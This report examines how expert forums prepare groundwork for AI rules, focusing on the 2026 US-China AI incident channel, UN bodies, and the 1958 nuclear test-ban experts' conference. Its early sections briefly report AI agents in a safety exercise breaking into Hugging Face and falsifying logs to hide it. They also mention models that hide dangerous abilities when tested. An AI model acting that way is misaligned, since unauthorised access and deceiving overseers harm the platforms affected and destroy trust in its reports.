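# International platforms for AI experts and the groundwork for global AI governance

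## What expert groundwork for AI rules consists of

Before governments can make precise promises to each other about artificial intelligence (AI), people with technical knowledge have to settle what the terms mean, what the evidence supports, how to test an AI model and how to check that governments keep their promises. Their answers are the groundwork of AI governance, and diplomats mostly do not produce them themselves.

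In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the new communication channel under one of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but did not define an incident. The two governments also used different names for the subject. Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue", while the White House spoke of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to an AFP report that Khaleej Times published as *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, but "serious" still has to be defined.

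Specialists whom the US broadcaster VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different predictions about which incidents would lead the two governments to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, using software tools) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would have required the US government to notify China's, while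 under Chan's somebody would first have had to estimate quickly how much damage the break-in did. If the two governments adopt different triggers without realising it, one may mistake the other's silence for concealment.

### The five products

A shared definition is worded precisely enough that two people who have never met would sort the same case the same way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI news that depends on such definitions. As the OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) illustrates, the monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which harm is plausible, and files other relevant news as "complementary information". The OECD put a May 2026 report about possible US-Chinese talks in that last group because the report described no harm or immediate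 danger. These categories do not rank harm by severity, which a threshold for "serious" would require.

Other basic terms are just as unsettled. Triolo expected the US and Chinese governments to begin with the definition of a frontier AI model, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. "Frontier" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so any fixed definition soon goes out of date. Some disagreements over terms are political. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasted the rights-based approach to risk in Canada, the US, the UK and the EU with China's approach, which ties risk more explicitly to sovereignty, social stability and national security. It concluded that states will never fully align on one definition of AI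 safety. A narrow term such as "reportable incident" looks easier to agree on. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, put shared definitions first among four functions of a proposed dialogue, ahead of routine information sharing, notification procedures and reviews after an incident.

Agreed evidence is a joint account of what researchers know, including where their findings conflict. For example, the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts from 37 countries, describes contrasting findings on how AI affects workers. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different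 results under different institutions. Negotiators who had each seen only one of these findings would probably ask for different rules.

Expert groundwork also includes common tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and governments that rely on different evaluations cannot easily compare results. The UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. A common test is also technically hard to write. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95%, and a test that every strong model passes cannot be used to rank them. Models can also memorise published answers during training, so researchers increasingly keep their questions private. An international test would therefore have to be shared among the parties but kept secret from everyone else. A model may also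 recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability. Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which could be a first step towards a common test.

Verification means using technical methods or inspections to check that another party is keeping an agreement. A test can show a government that a model is dangerous, but verification is needed to show that a foreign company ran the test on the version it later released and held back a version that failed. The UN panel noted that developers currently set their own risk thresholds, with no external verification. One technique under study is a classifier, a small program that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can apply it to a closed model only if the company gives them access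 to that internal activity, and a company has obvious reasons to refuse inspectors from a rival state. Not every agreement needs verification. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommended a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments. Such a channel can run on good faith for a while, but a binding limit on what companies may train or release would need verification.

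Working contacts are people on each side who know whom to call and have called before. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency, and logogram wants regular exchanges in quiet periods so that the line stays in use. It is unclear who would answer a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counted nine Chinese bodies with a stake in the matter, from the internet regulator to the army, none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risk. It also described several American agencies competing to lead. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

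### Who meets, and what they do together

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak under instructions and can commit their states. In mixed dialogues, or Track 1.5, officials, often in a private capacity, meet with experts from outside government. In unofficial dialogues, or Track 2, experts and former officials meet without representing their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981, though the practice is older.

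Less official formats offer candour. According to specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials in a mixed dialogue can go beyond their talking points and float an idea before it becomes policy, and the conversation can continue when official talks break down. People sometimes speak even more freely when no officials are present. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that hosts such meetings, cites a US-Chinese dialogue on nuclear strategy that brought together serving officials, military officers and think-tank experts from 2004 to 2019. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of unofficial talks that later became official.

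This groundwork is not binding. An idea from an unofficial meeting takes effect only when it passes into government decisions through a confidential briefing, a memo, or a participant who returns to a ministry and argues for it. Practitioners call this transfer. USIP's specialists judged that both unofficial and mixed dialogues work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. That is a judgment by practitioners, and the Oslo talks are a success selected in hindsight from many dialogues, so neither shows how often transfer happens.

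Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. This lets an official test a concession without being publicly named as its source. But because participants may repeat the information itself, an engineer who describes an unpublished weakness in a company's model has no assurance that it will stay confidential. Chatham House holds some events off the record when the Rule is not strict enough, and work on common tests or verification would often need something even stricter, such as a confidentiality agreement.

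Meetings differ in their tasks as well as their membership. Assessing evidence means reviewing existing research and reporting what it supports, without bargaining over policy. The UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 100 AI experts, makes no policy recommendations either. Negotiating means trading commitments, which only governments can do. In joint technical work, experts from several countries develop such things as tests, measuring methods or technical standards together. Exchanging information falls between assessment and negotiation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposed a dialogue that would be "not a negotiation at all", in which each side would explain how it finds and reduces a specific risk.

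Assessment produces agreed evidence. Common tests and verification methods come from joint technical work, because people have to build them and try them out. Experts can draft a definition of a term such as "serious incident", but only negotiators can adopt it. Any task that brings the same people together repeatedly also builds contacts between them.

### Where the knowledge is

Few organisations have inside knowledge of the most advanced AI products, which sets AI apart from many regulated technologies. The UN panel reported that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15%, and all other countries together 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of all these models.

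These shares cover only known computing clusters, so they miss any that companies and armed forces have not disclosed. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of expertise, since China had 15% of the computing power but accounted for about a third of the notable models. Even so, anyone who wants to know how developers train and safeguard a frontier model has to ask a small number of companies, nearly all in two countries.

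The UN panel found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow changes in AI. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Companies also design most of the safety evaluations of their own AI systems, whereas in pharmaceuticals and aviation, independent assessors follow an established procedure. Academics depend on the same companies for access to closed models. The panel also cited a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in major AI governance discussions.

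Governments seem aware of the gap. A consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Any forum for this work faces one of two problems. A meeting of officials alone will usually lack the knowledge that groundwork requires, while a meeting that includes company engineers gives a role to people whose employers have a stake in the outcome.

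### The claim that platforms are missing

Several kinds of forum already do some of this work. Official talks, such as the US-Chinese dialogue and the UN's Global Dialogue, let governments state positions and make commitments. Scientific panels review research for governments. AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, compare methods through an international network. Mixed and unofficial dialogues keep experts from rival countries talking. Research collaborations set shared agendas and sometimes run joint tests. Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies and regulators can adopt.

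The claim that the world lacks places for technical and policy experts to prepare AI rules can have a strong or a weak meaning. The strong version is that no adequate platform exists, where a platform is a forum that meets repeatedly and has known members, rules and a purpose. A single forum that regularly produced groundwork which governments then used would refute this version. The weak version is that many platforms exist but none combines the features the work needs, including technical people from the leading companies of both countries, continuity, protection for what participants disclose, and a channel to government.

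The list above is long enough to count against a careless version of the strong form. In 2024 Chatham House pointed to several promising mechanisms for exchange between scientists and policymakers, including the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. The weak form has more support. The UN panel called other expert groups valuable but limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity, though it said this while explaining why the world needed the panel. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, observed that most participants in unofficial AI dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, with very few technical or industry experts. Later meetings may have narrowed this gap.

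The weak form also assumes that one forum has to combine all the features. A panel might supply the evidence, safety institutes the tests, and an unofficial dialogue the contacts. Together they could lay the groundwork, so long as somebody passes the results between them.

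## What talks between governments can and cannot do

Governments agree on most cross-border rules through official talks, which follow roughly the same course each time. Leaders announce that their governments will talk, and each side picks a lead ministry, which sends delegates with instructions. The two sides settle an agenda, meet, and try to agree on a text. Every step calls for some technical knowledge. The United States and China have now gone through most of these steps twice, under two American presidents.

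### The leaders' mandate

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open a government channel on AI, but the two sides described it differently from the start. According to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, the White House announced talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI. Brookings added that in US-Chinese meetings "AI" had come to mean everything from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to face-swapping apps and ChatGPT. These subjects need different specialists and belong to different ministries, so somebody who knows the technology has to narrow such a mandate to a few problems that two delegations can discuss.

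The second mandate came in May 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and announced that official AI talks would resume. Ryan Hass, a China specialist and former US official, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the leaders had raised the expectation of some progress by September because they knew they would meet again in Washington then. Such a deadline pushes ministries to act, but it also favours results that officials can reach in four months.

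The two names for the dialogue date from the September summit. According to the White House fact sheet, as reported by Khaleej Times, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. US officials now use it routinely. Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

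Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but American officials apply "SI" to the models people use today. A negotiator therefore could not tell from the term alone whether a written promise about "SI" covered all AI or only the most powerful systems.

### The lead ministry

In 2026 China and the United States assigned talks on AI to their trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September for economic and trade talks, and the teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation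 mechanism. The two governments were in effect starting again, since they had already held a "first meeting" on AI in Geneva in 2024.

This arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He have their leaders' attention, and the September talks were already the eighth round under the trade mechanism. IAPS concluded from past US-Chinese dialogues on shared risks that they can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value. One of its models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. The trade mechanism provides regular meetings, but its scope is broad, running from tariffs to investment.

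The Treasury did have some knowledge of AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent described in May 2026 its work with the 11 largest American banks to patch software vulnerabilities, and said that the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their new models. But when CNBC asked about licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Bessent had no knowledge of them and pointed to the Commerce Department, which decides on them. Bessent therefore leads the AI talks without running the chip policy that Beijing keeps raising in them. A finance ministry is also unlikely to have its own staff who can test models for dangerous biological knowledge, so it has to borrow them. On the Chinese side, it may be unclear which body to borrow them from, since Asia Society counted nine with a stake in AI risk.

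### Instructions

Official delegates speak under instructions, so if one asks whether foreign inspectors might examine an American model, the question is close to an offer, and the other side will report it home as one. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI for seven years, told Brookings that such dialogues let people explore ideas while their governments keep total deniability.

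Delegates' instructions also have to fit what their leaders have said in public, and American leaders have left their delegates little room to negotiate. Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and spoke of building US best practices and values into the guardrails before extending them to the rest of the world. In September, according to The Straits Times, Trump agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. After that, an American delegate can hardly suggest a joint limit on training new models, even if the delegate privately thinks the idea deserves study.

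Chinese delegates presumably work under similar constraints, though less of the discussion behind those constraints is public. Their foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that position in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A Chinese delegate would need permission to propose a purely bilateral regime.

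Good instructions depend on good analysis, which officials have too little time to do. Edelman recalled that people in government cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outside specialists to identify possible directions. Edelman has an interest in saying this, as someone who helps run the kind of dialogue that would supply such advice, but the claim is consistent with the UN panel's finding that most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

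### The agenda: Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-Chinese meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China described the exchange as deep, professional and constructive, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*). The delegations discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI for economic and social progress. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector.

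Hass remembers the meeting as "shambolic". He says the two sides had not done the diplomatic preparation, so they arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting could achieve. The Biden administration did not try again.

In a roadmap written before the Geneva meeting, Brookings warned that without common objectives the channel might become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". It proposed narrower topics, such as how rigorously each side should test military AI before fielding it, standards for sharing data on climate or disease, and compatible labels for AI-generated content. It advised both sides to leave out American controls on chip exports, which Washington would not bargain over, and Chinese surveillance, where American condemnation would achieve nothing. By the Chinese account, at least one of these two subjects came up anyway.

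Geneva is weaker evidence for the value of expert groundwork than it may seem. Hass, who was out of government by then, blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation, and competent diplomats can align two agendas without engineers. Technical experts would have helped with the content. "Testing", for example, could mean checking whether a chatbot gives bomb-making advice or whether a targeting system mistakes a bus for a tank, so two delegations can agree to discuss testing without noticing that they mean different things.

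Another problem by 2026 was that AI shared the agenda with trade. The September summit that produced the incident channel also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a longer trade truce. In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. AP's report on the speech, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), covered the trade balance and the expiring truce but did not mention AI.

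On 16 November, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the move. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for a business summit, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times).

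Linking AI to other issues gets leaders to discuss it. Edelman found it remarkable that any technology ranked among the top five issues between the two presidents. But the link also exposes the AI talks to unrelated disputes. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may stop along with the mechanism that hosts it.

### Who is in the room

Intergovernmental talks generally do not include companies or civil society, as Edelman said in the podcast. That made sense for nuclear weapons, because states owned the bombs and employed the people who built them. In AI, it excludes the companies that hold most of the inside knowledge.

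Company executives do sometimes attend. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended both the May and September summits, according to The Straits Times. But bringing an executive whose company sells the chips that the two governments are quarrelling over is different from bringing an engineer who can explain why a safety test failed.

Governments can also consult companies beforehand, as Bessent said his was doing, which helps officials answer the questions they expect. When a Chinese delegate asks an unexpected question, such as how an American laboratory would notice that a model was hiding an ability, the American official has to ask the company, find out how much of the answer Washington will release, and reply at the next round. With rounds two months apart, a conversation that two engineers could finish in an afternoon might take most of a year.

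### The incident channel and the November round

The incident channel was largely the work of officials. Bessent focused on it in his preparatory meetings with the Chinese side, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kelly and colleagues noted that US officials announced plans for the channel before the two presidents met. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement. InfoCom found that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start or what information each side would share.

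The United States and China already have hotlines, whose problems show why such details matter. The military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to logogram. A runaway software agent could finish its work in that time. The existing lines also lack staff who can describe an AI incident and judge its significance. Calls sometimes go unanswered too, as American ones did after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during the dispute over an alleged spy balloon in 2023. Better technical staff would fix the first two problems but not the third, which is political.

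Paul Triolo, the China technology consultant, told VOA what the new channel still needs. Each government first needs a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can only share incidents it knows about. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and the channel needs staff, probably technical people from AI safety institutes or new regulators. Triolo expected that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, Sisson said, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

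These questions suited the next round of talks, which the White House had promised by November. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the date of 27 November. Their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics, partly in person and partly online, which is the preparation Hass found missing in 2024.

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the round took place, and neither government appears to have announced a threshold for alerts or said who will staff the line. They may have met quietly and settled some of this, but companies and regulators that would have to report incidents could not act on a private understanding.

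Expectations were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship would allow. If he is right, better groundwork would not have produced much more.

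### The text: an agreement that nobody wrote down

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not if a single drone strike is not a major operation. The Chinese account is even vaguer. In the Xinhua version quoted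 in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI-compiled list of targets is involved in the decision, but it is hard to believe that the presidents had this in mind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and urged people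 to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Military planners and AI engineers could write such scenarios together, and negotiators could then test draft wording against them.

Preparatory work also has to keep up with the technology. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings treated ChatGPT as the model that had set off the new wave of policy, and labels for AI-generated content seemed a good topic for the two governments. By September 2026, Bessent was talking about autonomous agents that nobody can control and about cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. A 2024 agreement on labels would have had some use, but it would not have covered most of these risks. Edelman said that Chinese participants now also say the technology is moving faster than their government can follow, a complaint American officials have made for years.

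### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations has a different kind of official forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every state. Governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, and the General Assembly established it by consensus the following year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. Technology companies, academics and civil society groups also took part, so the Dialogue is not closed in the way Edelman described.

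The UN's global dialogue has no mandate to negotiate. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its tasks as discussing international cooperation, sharing best practices and lessons, and facilitating open and inclusive discussion. Time is also limited. If 170 states each spoke for five minutes, they would need more than 14 hours, which is about all the time available in a two-day meeting.

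Much of the useful work therefore happened beforehand. From January the organisers held regional, thematic and online consultations, which drew the 1,500 submissions. In more than 500 of them, respondents asked for the process to continue after July, according to a UN release reported by the South African site IT-Online. Unlike most other groups, governments ranked safety below capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power and data that poorer countries lack. This ranking of themes helps organisers plan sessions, but it does not show negotiators what a safety rule should require.

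In their statements, governments did not agree on the basis for a common approach to AI. A post on EJIL: Talk! compared the statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules, but few suggested a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace and security. Access to the technology was the most common theme and, according to the post, the one that could yield commitments.

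Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

The same week, the agency launched a smaller body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but the US and Chinese governments, academics and civil society are not represented.

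The Dialogue reconvenes in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first session. An annual meeting gives the world's governments a regular place to state their positions, and countries that have had no say elsewhere value that. Other people would have to work between sessions on anything that needs drafts and revisions.

### Summits, blocs and governmental experts

A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Governments and companies from both the United States and China attended the Bletchley summit, and its declaration acknowledged the risks as well as the potential of frontier AI. In Seoul, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. But each host set a new agenda. The Paris summit shifted the emphasis from safety to investment and action, and the United States and Britain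 declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit gave more weight to development and access. The series has no permanent secretariat to carry unfinished technical work from one host to the next.

China launched its own organisation, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it had 37 by late November, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an opinion piece in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Most members are in the global South, including Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, but Russia has also joined. The United States leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories want secure AI supply chains that depend less on China. The opinion piece compares the two groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but also gives good reasons to doubt the comparison. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration,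 Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance within days of signing the latest Pax Silica text. A standing organisation could employ technical staff for years, which the summits cannot, but staff in Shanghai would be working without the United States, where most of the leading models are made.

UN groups of governmental experts combine negotiation with expert work. The UN convened six of them on cybersecurity between 2004 and 2021, each with 15 to 25 members from different states. Edelman, who worked with one for years, said in the podcast that the experts try to anticipate where policy is going and write down common understandings, and governments can then adopt some, all or none of them. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online, and the General Assembly called on all states to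 be guided by them. The next group, in 2017, could not agree on a report.

Edelman likened these groups to unofficial dialogues because governments can reject the result. Governments probably had less freedom to do so in practice, because they nominated the members, many of whom were serving diplomats, and every member had to accept the final report. Such a group can produce careful wording on a technical subject and pass it directly to governments, but a political quarrel can stop it just as it can stop ordinary talks.

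### What only governments can do

Official talks are still necessary. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* valued the unofficial meetings between leading thinkers of the two countries but held that nothing can substitute for direct engagement between governments. Only states can make binding promises to each other, pay for inspectors, and punish a company that breaks a rule. The Commerce Department's November restrictions on remote access to chips changed what Chinese AI developers could rent abroad, which no expert forum could have done. The domestic reporting systems that Triolo wants also need governments, because companies can ignore recommendations unless the law requires them to comply.

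Leaders can also agree on a principle without much expert help. They don't need to understand neural networks to say that a human should decide whether to start a war, and in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a principle can help even before anyone defines it, because it gives officers and officials on both sides a reason to object when a colleague proposes leaving a decision to a machine.

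Governments need experts more when a promise concerns something that people have to measure or inspect. Wu Xinbo, an international relations specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams on both sides should now communicate more closely to put the presidents' understandings into practice. For the promise on military decisions, such teams would need people who know how commanders use AI and what records a system keeps of who approved what. Each government would also have to let them discuss at least part of that with the other side.

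## How scientists prepared the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

Governments have let rival experts discuss closely guarded weapons before. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the two Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check a ban on nuclear weapons tests. States did not agree on a treaty banning all such tests until 1996. In the intervening years, scientists agreed on methods and set up a working monitoring network, but they also got some numbers badly wrong.

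By 1958, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public in many countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were willing to stop testing, but they disagreed about how to detect cheating.

### The Conference of Experts

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed technical talks in April 1958, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted in May. The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August and held 30 formal sessions. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed one panel, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania formed the other.

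The two sides prepared differently, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants. James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western panel. The US government chose American scientists with a range of moderate views on a ban and left out Edward Teller, a prominent opponent. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, but their delegation also included Semyon Tsarapkin, a leading Soviet diplomat. The Americans brought as advisers only three fairly junior State Department officials, one of them aged 28.

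Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the American scientists that their task was a "purely scientific technical job" and expected them to need no political guidance. But nobody told them what size of explosion the United States could accept missing, and the size of any monitoring network depended on that. The National Security Council's 45-minute discussion of the test ban that spring had included about five minutes on detection.

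Politics still came up on the first day, when the Soviet delegation wanted the West to agree in advance that a successful conference would mean an end to testing. Scoville, who advised the American team, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way.

The scientists then reviewed each method of detection. Explosions in the air give off sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, seismologists looked at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station should first record a push, whereas an earthquake usually pulls the ground inwards at some stations.

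Soviet and Western scientists did some of this work jointly. When the Soviets presented theoretical figures for how far away instruments could pick up sound waves, three Western scientists spent the night analysing more than 200 observations of actual tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes. The scientists had almost no data on underground tests. The American case on underground detection rested on the only deep underground test the United States had carried out, Rainier, which took place in Nevada in September 1957 and had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

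The scientists then had to design a network of control posts. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90% of one-kiloton underground explosions, because weak signals fade quickly and at least five stations had to detect the first movement clearly. William Penney, the head of the British team, offered a compromise of about 170 posts on land and some ships, designed around explosions of five kilotons. Fisk asked Washington whether this was an acceptable risk but got no answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend the compromise anyway.

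With this network, the experts expected to recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave an estimated 20 to 100 earthquakes a year worldwide that they could not distinguish from a nuclear explosion.

This estimate started a political dispute over a technical report. Any of those events might be a hidden test, and the only conclusive proof was radioactive material from the site. Even at Rainier, where investigators knew where the bomb had gone off, they needed more than two months to find any. The estimate therefore affected how often foreign inspectors might ask to search a country's territory, and the Soviet government saw such inspectors as potential spies. If the number went up, governments would have to accept either more searches or more unexplained events, and they could not use seismology to decide between the two.

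The experts' report said only that the control organisation "can" send an inspection team. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a separate decision each time, with a veto for each member, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty), a technical history by Richards and Zavales (1996).

### New data and deadlock

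Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. In the preceding weeks, the United States had set off a series of underground explosions in Nevada, two of which gave useful seismic data. American scientists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's signal, at magnitude 4.25 instead of about 4.06. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the lower figure meant that many more earthquakes looked like a bomb of that size. The first movement of the ground was also harder to see than they had thought.

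On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that the number of unidentifiable earthquakes was at least ten times the earlier estimate. Later that month Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that the number was probably between 700 and 3,000 a year. The Soviets had agreed in principle to foreign control posts on their soil on the basis of the earlier estimate, and they refused to discuss the new one for most of 1959.

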